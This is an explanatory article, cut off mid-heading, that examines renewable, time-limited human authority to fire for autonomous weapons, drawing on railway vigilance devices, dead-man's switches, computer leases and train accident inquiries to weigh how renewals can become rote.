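# Dead-man's switches and railway vigilance devices as models for renewable military authority to fire

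## What is a heartbeat on the authority to fire?

A heartbeat on the authority to fire is a proposed safeguard for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. The weapon's permission to attack expires after a set period unless a human acts again to extend it. Railways have used similar controls for about a century to guard against drivers who collapse or fall asleep. Programmers use a similar method to keep computer networks working correctly when connections fail.

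Suppose an army sends a group of armed drones over a stretch of road, with authority to attack military vehicles for ten minutes. An officer at a control station can extend that authority by ten minutes at a time for as long as the mission lasts. If she does nothing, each drone stops attacking when its own clock runs out, without needing an order to stop. It may keep flying, watch the road or return to base.

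With a kill switch, the drones attack until someone orders them to stop. Someone has to notice the trouble, decide to act and get the order through, so a jammed radio or a dead officer can leave the drones shooting. Under renewable authority, the same failures make the drones hold fire, because they may shoot only while renewals keep arriving.

Renewable authority to fire is therefore permission that a human grants for a limited time and that only a human can extend. A mechanism inside the weapon ends the permission when the time runs out, without needing to receive a message. Each extension is a renewal, the time allowed between renewals is the renewal interval, and the loss of authority when no renewal arrives is a lapse. Some authority always remains after the human stops paying attention, and this is called residual authority. With a ten-minute interval, if a shell kills the officer one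 minute after she renews, the drones may go on attacking for nine more minutes. If she stops functioning at a random moment, residual authority lasts five minutes on average.

Designers choose how a system responds when the heartbeat stops, and they have sometimes chosen an unsafe response. The US Strategic Air Command fitted nuclear bombers with a system that, once armed, would detonate the weapons if the aircraft fell below a set height, on the assumption that the enemy had shot it down.

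### Trams, trains and file servers

A dead-man's switch is a control that stops the machine when the operator lets go of it. Interest in it grew with electric trams and urban railways in the early twentieth century. A steam locomotive carried a fireman, who could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed, but one person could run an electric tram alone. The Birney Safety Car, a small American tram built for a crew of one, brought the switch into wide use. The 1918 Malbone Street wreck in Brooklyn added to the pressure to fit it everywhere, although the driver had not been incapacitated. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States since 1982 has also had one.

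A driver who collapses onto a dead-man's pedal can keep it pressed down, so railways adopted the vigilance device, which requires a fresh action from the driver at intervals and brakes the train if none comes. Americans call it an alerter and Germans call it SIFA, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*. In a common German version, the driver holds a pedal down and briefly releases it every 30 seconds.

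In a network of computers, silence from a machine can mean that it has crashed or that the connection has failed. Programmers therefore make machines send a signal at regular intervals, called a heartbeat, and treat its absence as a reason to stop relying on the sender.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) puts the time limit into the permission itself. A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". Gray and Cheriton used leases to prevent workstations from relying on out-of-date files. A workstation keeps a local copy of a file so that it need not contact the central server at every use, and nobody should change the original while the workstation still relies on the copy. In their example, the workstation receives a ten-second lease. Five seconds later it can use its copy without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it must check with the server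 first. When someone wants to install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it cannot reach one, it waits for that lease to expire before installing the new version.

The last step is the attractive one for weapons. A headquarters that has lost contact with its drones cannot know what they are doing, but it can know the time after which none of them may fire. For that to hold, the drone's clock has to run out no later than headquarters expects. Gray and Cheriton handle this by shortening the term at the receiving end:

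t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the message's travel time, m_proc is the processing time at each end, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If an officer grants 600 seconds, the message takes two seconds to travel and be processed, and the clocks may differ by one second, then the drone can count on 597 seconds from the moment the grant arrives.

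The length of a lease is a compromise. A lease of zero seconds means asking permission every time. An infinite lease lasts until someone revokes it, and it shares the kill switch's weakness that the revocation may never arrive after a communications failure. Gray and Cheriton recorded file traffic on a system called V and calculated from it that a ten-second lease would cut the checking messages to a tenth of what a zero lease required. Total traffic at the server would be only 4.5% higher than with an infinite lease. A short lease would therefore add little traffic and be far safer than an infinite one, because it would expire even if communications failed.

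A computer renews as reliably the thousandth time as the first, but an officer probably would not. Over an eight-hour shift, an officer would renew 48 times at ten-minute intervals and 480 times at one-minute intervals. The shorter interval leaves authority in force for less time after renewals stop, but it is also more likely to make renewing a habit.

### Presence, alertness and judgement

A renewal might prove that someone is present, that they are alert, or that they have judged the authority should continue. A device can prove one of these without proving the others.

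Presence means only that somebody is at the controls. The dead-man's switch tests for this, and Americans call the lever on a lawn mower an "operator-presence control". Alertness means that the person is awake and able to respond. The vigilance device tests for this by requiring a new action each time. Judgement means that the person has considered what has changed since the last renewal and decided that the weapon should keep its authority to fire. A computer lease involves none of the three, since software renews it and the renewal shows only that one machine can reach another.

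A train driver exercises judgement by driving, as when he slows for a signal or a curve, so the vigilance device only has to detect whether he has stopped functioning. But the drones in the example fly themselves and choose their own targets, so renewing the authority to fire may be the only time the officer exercises judgement.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, say that before any single attack a commander needs enough information, without relying on the machine's own assessment, to tell combatants from civilians and to decide that the military objective outweighs the harm to civilians. If he lacks it, he must hold fire. An officer renewing authority for ten minutes has a harder task, because she is answering for attacks whose details are not yet settled. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*,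 identify this as a core problem of autonomous weapons, because the environment triggers them and the user does not know the specific target, time or place of the attack that will follow. She can still judge the situation, including whether refugees have started to use the road or friendly troops have reached it.

The drones receive the same signal whether the officer has spent three minutes studying the video or has pressed the button from habit, and either press renews their authority to fire for another ten minutes. A press from habit is a rote renewal. It can prove that the officer is present and perhaps alert, but the log will record it as a decision.

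### Who has proposed it

No armed force has publicly described a weapon whose authority to fire lapses at set intervals unless a human renews it. Time limits without routine renewal are much more common. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommend them among other controls. US policy already includes a time limit. Paul Scharre, in a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, interprets it as ruling out weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

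Michael Carey comes closest to a full proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues that the war in Ukraine has made human approval of every attack unworkable, because jamming cuts the link to operators and they face more engagements than they can review. He proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify each by risk, cap the autonomy that weapons may use there and activate the cell for a limited time. The drone carries the map and a clock from launch. When the time runs out, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

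Under Carey's scheme, the authority to fire stops if no signal comes, and a human must act to restart it, though he proposes no regular rhythm and sets no maximum length for a window. The authority can lapse even under jamming because that requires only a clock, but renewing it in mid-flight requires a working link, and Carey assumes that links fail. Any renewable authority would also have this problem.

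The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June, comes close to requiring a heartbeat. It would require weapons to complete engagements within a designated timeframe and forbid them to extend their own time limits without explicit human authorization. A weapon that could not finish within its limits would have to break off, and an operator and a commander would have to assess what went wrong and recommend changes before anyone prepared to engage again. This review requires judgement, so a button press would not satisfy it. But it is required only after an engagement has failed to stay within its limits, so a mission that seemed to be going well would never trigger it.

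The Senate Armed Services Committee based the autonomous weapons and AI provisions in its draft of the annual defence bill mainly on a rival text. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft calls for methods of intervention or termination and for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A kill switch would provide the method of termination.

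International drafting leaves the same choice open. The UN expert group's working draft on autonomous weapons, the CCW GGE LAWS (2025) rolling text, would limit how long a weapon operates and how many engagements it undertakes on its own. It also asks that states be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization, so a state could comply with a stop order alone or with a weapon that stops by itself. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

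Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, states the principle that silence means stop most directly. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he proposes that a weapon pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorization does not arrive in time, instead of "continuing because no one said no". In a second article there, in August, he proposes that permission shrink at once when the evidence behind it fails, for example when satellite navigation becomes unreliable. It should return only after good evidence has persisted, independent sources have confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input. Permission therefore depends on the state of the evidence rather than a fixed interval, and restoring it does not always require a human.

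Oktenli also answers the objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously and so create a sanctuary. He argues that full authority on degraded evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and that a weapon without permission to engage can still navigate, track a target or relay data. This is persuasive when the weapon's sensors are degraded, but weaker as a defence of strict renewable authority, under which a drone with working sensors and a tank in plain view would have to hold fire because the officer's message could not get through. Oktenli's August article would let some classes of target remain eligible in such conditions, if several independent sensors on board agree. An army that adopted a strict heartbeat would have to accept losing the chance to attack those targets.

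Others would put the human decision at a different point. Gubrud and Altmann want one for each use of force, which amounts to a lease of zero length. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) puts it before the mission, in an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients settle their medical treatment ahead of time. Commanders would work through the weapon's decisions in simulation, slowed down for fast systems and speeded up for slow ones. Devitt argues that people cannot hurry reflective reasoning or stay well informed through long, uneventful operations. Both points count against requiring an officer to decide every ten minutes through a quiet night. However, a directive written the day before cannot take account of new events, such as a bus breaking down on the road, which favours renewal.

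The officer can see the road, if she looks. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation telling the UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little if any judgement. Carey makes the same complaint about people who approve a machine's targets in seconds. A renewal is also a button press, and most renewals would follow ten minutes in which nothing went wrong. Being asked again would give the officer real control if it made her look at the road, but renewing could instead become a reflex.

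## How do vigilance devices and dead-man's switches work?

A dead-man's switch is a spring-loaded handle or pedal. While the driver holds it down, the motors can draw current and the brakes stay off. When he lets go, the spring returns it to its resting position, which cuts the current and applies the brakes. The driver must press continuously rather than at intervals, and the simplest versions act without warning. This quick response suits machines that can maim someone in a second or two. American rules require a lawn mower's blade to stop within three seconds after the user releases the lever.

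A heavy enough weight can defeat a traditional dead-man's handle. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983), a study of the German device, notes that "a man, a dead body, or any object of sufficient weight" could operate the handle.

A held control also needs an unbroken connection between the hand and the machine. In a tram, this is a short rod or wire. An officer with drones thirty kilometres away would depend on radio, and each drone would have to treat every gap in the signal as a released handle. Permission that lasts for an interval would let the drones keep their authority to fire through short gaps, but they could also keep it for a while after the officer stopped renewing it.

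### The German cycle

The SIFA adds a timer to the pedal. The driver holds down the pedal, or one of several levers and buttons around the cab, and must release it briefly before the timer runs out. Each release restarts the timer. If he is still pressing after 30 seconds, a lamp lights. At 32.5 seconds a horn also sounds, and at 35 seconds the device stops the train. It also applies the emergency brake if he lets go for more than five seconds, so it keeps the protection of the older handle.

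The device's reaction time therefore depends on how the driver collapses. Braking begins five seconds after his foot slides off the pedal, but if his weight stays on it, braking begins 35 seconds after he last released it.

The lamp and horn warn a driver who is fit but busy, so that not every missed release stops the train. Most drivers seldom need the warnings because they release the pedal in a steady rhythm of their own. Peter and colleagues found that people could keep up this rhythm even while dozing. Constantly pressing the pedal is also hard on the body. When the researchers interviewed about 50 drivers, older ones in particular complained of back and leg pain after long journeys, and some blamed the pedal for their varicose veins.

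The International Union of Railways (UIC) specifies a very similar cycle for trains that cross borders in leaflet 641, *Conditions to be fulfilled by automatic vigilance devices used in international traffic* (2001). The driver may press continuously for 30 seconds. An audible signal must follow within 2.5 seconds, and within another 2.5 seconds the device must cut the power and start emergency braking. The same two steps follow if the driver is not pressing anything. The times may vary by 15%, so a compliant device could take about 40 seconds to start braking. Railways may also agree on longer intervals among themselves. The device must be on by the time the train reaches 20 km/h.

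Under Leaflet 641, the driver can reset the device with the pedal until the emergency brake comes on. After that, he must also take another step, such as releasing the brakes or switching the power back on, so a driver who comes round and presses the pedal out of habit will not set the train moving again. The drones could follow the same rule. Once their authority had lapsed, the ordinary renewal button would no longer restore it, and the officer would have to activate them again.

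### The American alerter

An alerter requires periodic action from the driver rather than constant pressure. The driver can press a reset button, but moving the throttle, brakes, horn or bell also resets the timer automatically. This assumes that somebody working the controls is awake, although automation can weaken that assumption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), at least three of six such automatic resets must be working at any time. When the timer runs out, an alarm sounds. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, a visual signal comes on at least five seconds before the alarm. If the driver still does nothing, the alerter makes a penalty brake application.

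The interval depends on speed:

T = 2400 / v

Here T is the interval in seconds and v is the speed in miles per hour. The actual setting must be within ten seconds of T. At 45 mph the formula gives 53 seconds, and at 60 mph it gives 40. To find how far the train travels in that time, multiply the speed by the interval and divide by the 3,600 seconds in an hour:

d = v × T / 3600 = 2400 / 3600 = 2/3 mile

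The formula sets the interval in inverse proportion to speed, so a train travels two thirds of a mile between renewals whether it is going 45 mph or 60. Below 20 mph, the interval must instead be between 110 and 130 seconds.

| Speed | Interval | Range the rule allows | Distance covered in one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 120 s (middle of the fixed range) | 110 to 130 s | 0.33 mile |
| 25 mph | 96 s | 86 to 106 s | 0.67 mile |
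| 45 mph | 53 s | 43 to 63 s | 0.67 mile |
| 60 mph | 40 s | 30 to 50 s | 0.67 mile |
| 70 mph | 34 s | 24 to 44 s | 0.67 mile |

The ten-second tolerance matters more as trains go faster. At 60 mph, one compliant alerter could allow half a mile between renewals and another five sixths of a mile. At low speeds, the fixed range prevents excessively long intervals. Under the formula alone, a train moving at 5 mph would have eight minutes between renewals, and a stationary one would never have to renew.

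The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012) requires an alerter on the locomotive from which the driver controls the train, if it runs faster than 25 mph. The rule has applied to new locomotives since June 2013 and to all of them since January 2017. Most freight locomotives already had alerters when it was introduced. The regulator estimated that the requirement would cost $4.5 million over 20 years and save $2.3 million through fewer accidents, both in present value, but it expected the whole package of changes to save many times what it cost.

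One of the accidents behind the rule happened in July 2005 at Anding, Mississippi, where a freight train passed a red signal and hit another head-on, killing all four crew members. The leading locomotive of the train that passed the red signal had no alerter. Investigators calculated that an alerter would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes after the train passed the preceding signal, according to the same 2012 Federal Railroad Administration document. That is once every 48 to 60 seconds, the interval the present formula gives for speeds between 40 and 50 mph.

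Passenger trains come under separate rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automated monitoring* section lets each railway set the alerter timing, taking account of its top speed and signalling, and allows older locomotives to use a dead-man's switch instead of an alerter. The *Alerters* section, which covers the fastest class of American passenger trains, has a stricter reset than the freight rule. After a missed response the brakes come fully on, and the driver must both acknowledge the alerter and give a braking command to regain control.

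The regulator last changed the freight rule in December 2012, when it revised the timing paragraph in response to petitions from manufacturers, railways and others. It has since amended other parts of the locomotive standards. A July 2025 rule updated addresses, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Expanding Certain Locomotive Wheel Set Diameter Variations* (2026), published in August, deals only with wheels. The regulator has also completed a rule on brake maintenance, and its 2025 proposal for that rule included no change to alerters.

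### Measuring the interval in distance

A device can also measure distance directly. The Railway Gazette's *Space-Interval Driver's Vigilance Device* (1955) describes a Swiss apparatus that ran down as the locomotive travelled. If the driver did not respond, it sounded a warning, then switched off the motors and applied the brakes. UIC permits the same approach if the device matches the standard timings at about 100 km/h. At that speed a train covers 833 metres in 30 seconds. A device set to 833 metres would allow a minute at 50 km/h and 15 seconds at 200 km/h. The American formula allows two thirds of a mile, or 1,073 metres, which is about 240 metres more.

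The Railway Gazette's claim that the Swiss apparatus gave the same factor of safety at every speed is true only of the distance the train covers before the device reacts. Braking distance rises roughly with the square of the speed, so a train that needs a mile to stop from 60 mph needs about a quarter of a mile from 30 mph. For the total stopping distance to stay constant, the interval before the device reacts would have to shrink faster than the speed rises.

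Distance is still a better measure than time for a train, because a train does harm when it reaches a hazard. An armed drone does harm by attacking, so its equivalent limit would be a number of attacks. In ten minutes, a group of drones might attack nothing on an empty road, or attack many times if a convoy arrives and they can strike every few seconds. An officer could instead authorize three attacks and have to renew that authority before a fourth. But an attack limit, like a distance limit, can last too long when nothing is happening. If the officer died while the road was empty, the drones would still be authorized to make three attacks for as long as they could fly. The American rule avoids this problem by switching to a fixed time at low speed. A weapon could similarly use both limits, with authority lapsing after three attacks or ten minutes, whichever came first.

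### Robots and presses

A held switch can fail when a factory operator is alert but frightened. A technician who programs an industrial robot often has to stand within reach of its arm, holding a portable control unit. With an ordinary held switch on the unit, the arm can move only while he presses the switch, and letting go stops it. But if the arm swings at him unexpectedly, or he gets an electric shock, he may clench his hand. This holds the switch down, so the robot keeps moving when he most needs it to stop.

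A three-position enabling switch stops the robot in either case. The arm cannot move when the technician is not touching the switch. A light squeeze brings the switch to its middle position, where the arm can move, and a hard squeeze pushes it past the middle and stops the arm. The arm stays stopped as he relaxes his grip and the switch passes back through the middle position. He has to let go completely and squeeze again before the arm can move. International robot safety standards require these switches on portable control units. They also generally limit the arm to 250 millimetres a second while someone works beside it, so an arm that takes half a second to stop would move at most 125 millimetres further.

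The enabling switch only permits movement, and the technician uses other buttons to move the arm. Renewable authority to fire is divided the same way, since a renewal permits attacks without ordering one. The lesson about panic may also apply. An officer under shellfire might press the renewal button repeatedly, and a device built like an alerter would accept every press. A designer who copied the robot switch could make a burst of frantic presses end the authority. But that would disarm the drones during an attack, perhaps just when the officer's troops needed them, so the choice is harder than it is in a factory.

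Metal presses often have a two-hand control. The operator must press two buttons at nearly the same moment, hold both while the press closes, and release both before the next stroke. This shows that the operator's hands are on the buttons, but not that he is paying attention. The buttons must also be far enough from the press that he cannot let go and reach it before it stops. American workplace rules calculate this distance by multiplying the stopping time by an assumed hand speed of 63 inches a second. If the press takes a quarter of a second to stop, the buttons must be about 16 inches away. The distance protects the operator while the press is stopping, but an army cannot protect people on a road in the same way.

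### From collapse to standstill

The worst moment for an operator to collapse is just after a renewal. The machine then has the whole interval ahead of it, followed by any warning period and the time it takes to stop:

E = I + W + S

E is the longest time the machine can remain dangerous after the operator fails, I is the renewal interval, W is the warning time and S is the stopping time. If the operator collapses at a random moment between renewals, replacing I with I/2 gives the average time.

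A German passenger train travelling at 100 km/h needs 28 seconds to stop if it brakes at one metre per second squared, a plausible rate in an emergency. If the driver collapses onto the pedal just after releasing it and pressing it again, E is 30 + 5 + 28, or 63 seconds, and the train travels almost 1.4 kilometres. If his foot comes off the pedal when he collapses, the train stops within 33 seconds.

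Heavy freight trains take much longer. A loaded American one can need a mile to stop from 60 mph, which takes two minutes if it slows evenly, at an average of 30 mph. The federal rule does not fix how long the alarm must sound before the brakes come on, but 20 seconds is a reasonable figure for illustration. E is then 40 + 20 + 120 seconds, or three minutes, in which the train covers two miles. Stopping takes two thirds of that time, so halving the 40-second interval would cut the total by only 11% while doubling the demands on the driver.

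For the drones, unlike the train, the interval makes up most of E. Suppose the interval is ten minutes, there is no warning period, and a missile fired in the last second takes 20 seconds to land. E is then 620 seconds, and halving the interval would cut it by 48%, to 320 seconds. An army therefore has much more to gain from short intervals than a railway does, and more reason to risk the habit they encourage.

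A train loses speed during its stopping time, so a collision late in the stop does less damage than one at the start. But a missile already in flight hits with full force even after the authority behind it has lapsed, unless someone can divert it or it can abort by itself. Designers have more control over the warning time than over the stopping time. The railway devices sound their final alarm after the interval has run out, which lengthens the exposure. With a ten-minute interval, a drone's control station could instead alert the officer at nine and a half minutes, and the authority would still end at ten.

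### When the power fails

That sum holds only if the device is working. If a vigilance device needed electricity to apply the brakes, a blown fuse would disable it, and the fault might stay hidden until a driver collapsed. In a typical design, therefore, an electric current holds a valve shut, and when the current fails, the valve opens and the brakes come on. Leaflet 641 requires the train to lose power and begin emergency braking if the device loses its supply current. The drawback is that the train stops unnecessarily whenever a fuse blows.

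The train's air brakes follow the same principle, because pressure in a pipe along the train keeps them off and a leak applies them. But a driver might collapse with his brake valve in the position that feeds air into the pipe, replacing the air that the device lets out. Leaflet 641 therefore requires air to escape appreciably faster than the valve can replace it. If a drone's authority to fire lapsed, the lapse would similarly need to override any order to fire already in its system.

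Cutting all power to a drone would make it crash, so its designers would have to apply the principle to the firing circuit alone. The circuit would stay closed only while the clock kept sending it a signal, so if the clock died, the drone would keep flying but be unable to fire. A frozen clock is more dangerous, because it could keep sending the signal with nine minutes always left to run. Electronics designers commonly prevent this with a separate timer, called a watchdog, which cuts the signal if the main clock stops advancing.

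Some faults stay hidden until someone tests for them. Before a train leaves its starting terminal, American rules require the crew or other staff to let the alerter's cycle run out and check that the penalty brake comes on. If the device on a passenger train fails during a journey, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a second person to take over its job. Someone who knows the signals and can apply the emergency brake must ride in the cab, or the driver must stay in constant communication with another crew member until the next terminal. An army could test its drones in a similar way, by letting one interval expire on the ground and checking that the firing circuit opens.

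## Can a driver keep renewing without paying attention?

A driver can keep renewing while dozing, even when the vigilance device is working properly, because it registers only that he has moved his foot or hand in time. Laboratory recordings show people making that movement between phases of light sleep, and practice seems to make them better at it. Crews have run past a red signal within a minute of renewing. But tired drivers miss alarms more often than rested ones, and a loud alarm wakes people, so the devices catch some drowsy drivers.

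### The Marburg recordings

Peter and colleagues at the University of Marburg noted that German drivers almost never triggered emergency braking by failing to operate the SIFA, and that the few cases occurred mostly during slow running and shunting. Yet the drivers they interviewed said drowsiness was fairly frequent, and all of them found fast night trains that ran for hours at a constant speed particularly strenuous. Some described drivers with closed eyes and dropping heads, or even snoring, who still released the pedal a few times unprompted before the first horn sounded.

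The researchers also watched drivers at work. Most released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, and kept this up while they concentrated on driving. At one release every 15 seconds, a driver would release the pedal 1,920 times in an eight-hour shift. The drivers said they could work the pedal "instinctively" after a couple of days, and after several months it was "second nature".

To find out what the brain was doing in the meantime, Peter and colleagues put volunteers in a dark, silent chamber with an original SIFA pedal and horn. They measured wakefulness with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Slow waves indicated drowsiness, and short bursts of faster waves called sleep spindles indicated light sleep. During the 160-minute sessions, the volunteers kept their eyes closed and had nothing to do but work the pedal.

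Slow waves filled one volunteer's recording, but he kept releasing the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. In the detailed traces, the slow waves gave way shortly before a release to a burst of fast activity, followed by the alpha waves of relaxed wakefulness. The foot moved during this brief arousal. Alpha activity peaked several seconds after the release, and then the slow waves often returned until just before the next one. When a volunteer slept past the end of the interval, the horn set off the same sequence.

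The volunteers therefore roused themselves for each release rather than pressing in their sleep, and sank back afterwards, so the device tested them only when they were awake. Peter and colleagues suspected conditioning, because the horn and the threat of an emergency stop are unpleasant and the body may learn to wake just in time to avoid them.

### What practice teaches

In 1990 the Marburg group published a comparison of 12 train drivers who knew the SIFA well and 12 truck drivers with no training on it. Both groups operated the device in the laboratory under extreme monotony. Nine train drivers reached light sleep at least once, compared with four truck drivers. Yet the train drivers triggered significantly fewer horn warnings relative to how often they fell into light sleep. They also made no errors that would have stopped a train, while the truck drivers made three. This suggests that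 operating the pedal is a poor measure of alertness.

The truck drivers drew fewer warnings than the train drivers while both were only slightly drowsy, but more once slow waves appeared in the EEG. Practice therefore helped the train drivers work the pedal when they were close to sleep, but not when they were nearly alert. A railway that has its drivers use the device for years is also teaching them to satisfy it while they doze. An army that drilled its officers in renewal, so that nobody let an authority lapse by mistake, might also teach them to renew while dozing.

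The skill put physical strain on the drivers. Their heart rates rose when they released the pedal after a phase of light sleep, and peaked after the release, when the effort no longer served any purpose. Professional experience did not reduce this strain. The Marburg group concluded that the stress of monotonous work comes from the effort of repeatedly regaining alertness rather than from the monotony itself.

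The experiments were small, and only 13 people in the comparison reached light sleep, four of them untrained. Truck drivers may also differ from train drivers in other ways, such as how short of sleep they were when they arrived. The 1983 work presents sample recordings without counting how often the pattern occurred, and Peter and colleagues ruled out general conclusions from it. A dark, silent chamber also encourages sleep far more than a cab does, and the volunteers had no train to drive or signals to watch for, so they had less reason to stay awake.

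Earlier road experiments partly answer that last objection. The group installed a simulated SIFA in a car and recorded the EEGs of people driving monotonous routes at night. The experimenter's observations and footage from a camera in the car both showed that the driving deteriorated markedly, but even people with no training on the device kept operating it satisfactorily. The group could not repeat the experiment on locomotives, partly because the railway authorities did not support it.

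All these results concern a cycle of 35 seconds or less. An officer who had to renew every ten minutes could hardly time her renewals while dozing, so she would depend on a warning before her authority lapsed. The warning might not make her more attentive. In the chamber, the horn produced the same brief arousal as the volunteers' own timing did, and a press made in that state satisfied the device. After each press the officer would have ten minutes in which to doze, compared with perhaps 15 seconds for a volunteer.

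### Beresfield, 1997

The volunteers in the chamber had no signals to read, but on 23 October 1997 a train crew in New South Wales, Australia, kept renewing while they missed two signals. Their coal train, 1,320 metres long and weighing 7,596 tonnes, passed a yellow caution signal and then a red stop signal, and ran into the back of another coal train beside Beresfield station. The driver and his observer, an assistant driver who sat across the cab, jumped from the train about 115 metres before the point of impact. They and a person on the platform were seriously injured.

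Either man could reset the vigilance device with a button. After 60 seconds without a reset, a light began to flash. After another 17 seconds a bell also began to ring, and 17 seconds later the brakes came on, 94 seconds after the last reset. The New South Wales Department of Transport's inquiry report, *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW, 23 October 1997*, gives the times that the locomotive's data logger recorded. The table also shows when the device was due to act, calculated from its settings on the assumption that nobody reset it or braked after the second press.

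| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30:15 | Train passes the caution signal at 45 km/h |
| 06:30:54 | One of the crew presses a reset button |
| 06:31:20 | One of the crew presses a reset button again |
| 06:31:46 | Train passes the stop signal at 63 km/h |
| 06:32:02 | Driver applies the emergency brake |
| 06:32:20 | Warning light due |
| 06:32:25 | Collision at 50 km/h |
| 06:32:37 | Bell due |
| 06:32:54 | Penalty brake due |

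The warning light was due only five seconds before the impact, and the penalty brake 29 seconds after it. At 63 km/h a train covers about 1,640 metres in 94 seconds. The two signals stood 1,404 metres apart, so after one press at the caution signal, the train could have passed the stop signal with nobody conscious in the cab.

A shorter interval would probably not have prevented the collision. The train needed 579 metres to stop from that speed, and it hit the other train 678 metres beyond the red signal. The brakes therefore had to come on within 99 metres of the signal, or by about 06:31:52, which was 32 seconds after the last press. Even a 35-second cycle like the SIFA's would have acted about three seconds too late. An even shorter cycle might have led the crew to press more often. They made the second press 26 seconds after the first, 34 seconds before the light was due, so the device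 had not prompted it. That press resembles the German drivers' self-paced releases.

Neither man could remember what the signals had shown. Technicians tested the signals and found no fault, and the logger recorded no reaction as the train passed them. Shortly before, near the previous station, the coal train's driver had waved back to the driver of a passing train. The inquiry therefore thought it unlikely that he was asleep, and judged that he was probably in a state that Canadian investigators describe as "essentially sleeping with our eyes open", in which a tired person can perform simple, familiar tasks but cannot respond quickly to critical ones.

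This diagnosis is an inference. A computer model of the crew's roster gave them a fatigue score of 83 to 84, only a little above the recommended maximum of 80 for high-risk work. The logger did not distinguish between the two buttons, so the observer may have made one or both presses, although both men said the person in the driving seat usually pressed the button. Either way, the presses showed that somebody in the cab could move a hand, but neither man responded to the signals. The second man gave no protection, perhaps because he had worked the same night shifts. The inquiry found the device "only effective in detecting a significant reduction in the level of consciousness".

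### Asleep between alarms

American investigators had suspected a reflex press seven years earlier, after a freight train failed to stop at a signal at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in August 1990 and collided with another. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) summarizes the board's conclusions at the time. Tests showed that the alerter would have begun an alarm cycle as the train approached the signal. The board thought the driver was probably distracted or in a microsleep, a sleep so short that the person may not notice it, and believed he could have cancelled the alarm while asleep "by a simple reflex action". The board inferred his state of mind from tests of the equipment, so its account is plausible but not directly observed.

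The evidence is better for a collision at Middleton, New Zealand, at about four in the morning on 8 December 2000. The driver remembered part of what happened, and an event recorder had timed his responses. If he did not move the controls for 50 seconds, his vigilance device would light a lamp, then sound a buzzer ten seconds later and apply the brakes ten seconds after that. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *express freight Train 828 and express freight Train 951, collision, Middleton* records that the device alerted him four times in the last six minutes. He took between 5 and 12 seconds to answer each time.

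The driver passed a yellow signal 90 seconds before the impact and later remembered seeing it. Fifty-six seconds before the impact, he answered an alert by closing the throttle, which was also a sensible way to prepare for a red signal. He "sort of woke up" beneath a road bridge 43 seconds before the impact, but did not brake until 20 seconds before it. His train passed the red signal and hit a departing freight train head-on. The three men aboard the two trains suffered only minor injuries. If he had touched nothing after closing the throttle, the lamp would have lit six seconds before the recorded time of the collision, and the brakes would have come on 14 seconds after it.

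The commission believed that the driver was close to sleep but closed the throttle deliberately, knowing what the next signal might show. His own estimate implies that he closed it in his sleep. He thought he had been asleep for about 400 metres when he reached the bridge, which takes 24 seconds at his speed, and he had closed the throttle only 13 seconds before the bridge. The commission's account is more likely, because a man who has just woken is a poor judge of distance. But that account is also worrying for anyone who wants to rely on renewals. The driver read the signal correctly and responded sensibly, which restarted the timer, and within seconds he was asleep.

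The driver was working his eleventh shift in a row and his sixth consecutive night. Other drivers told him after the collision that they too had fallen asleep in the cab for short periods.

A driver can also doze off and wake again, or crash, before the device next requires a response. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *express freight Train 530, collision with stationary shunt locomotive, New Plymouth* describes a mid-morning case in New Zealand in January 2002. The driver opened the throttle as he approached a yard and then fell asleep. During the next 50 seconds his train ran about 350 metres and sped up from 14 to 35 km/h. A colleague shouted "Stop" over the radio and woke him at about the moment the device's lamp was due to light. He braked and hit a parked locomotive at 7 km/h. Without the shout, the train would have covered the last 100 metres in about ten seconds and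 might have hit the locomotive just as the buzzer began.

The same weakness affects a control that the driver holds. In November 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, overturned on a sharp curve, killing seven passengers. It was travelling at about 73 km/h where the limit was 20 km/h. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness on a stretch of track where he had little to do, possibly because of a microsleep. The tram had a dead-man's switch, but it did not stop the tram, and a driver can keep hold of such a control during a short sleep.

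At Beresfield, Middleton and New Plymouth, the collision came 29, 14 and 5 seconds before the penalty brake was due. An officer could doze off for a minute just as easily, and with a ten-minute interval nothing would prompt her until long after she had woken. But accident reports give a one-sided picture, because when a vigilance device stops a train whose driver is asleep, there is usually no wreck to investigate. The collisions therefore show that drivers can keep renewing while barely attentive, but not how often the device succeeds.

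### Whether repeated alarms wake the driver

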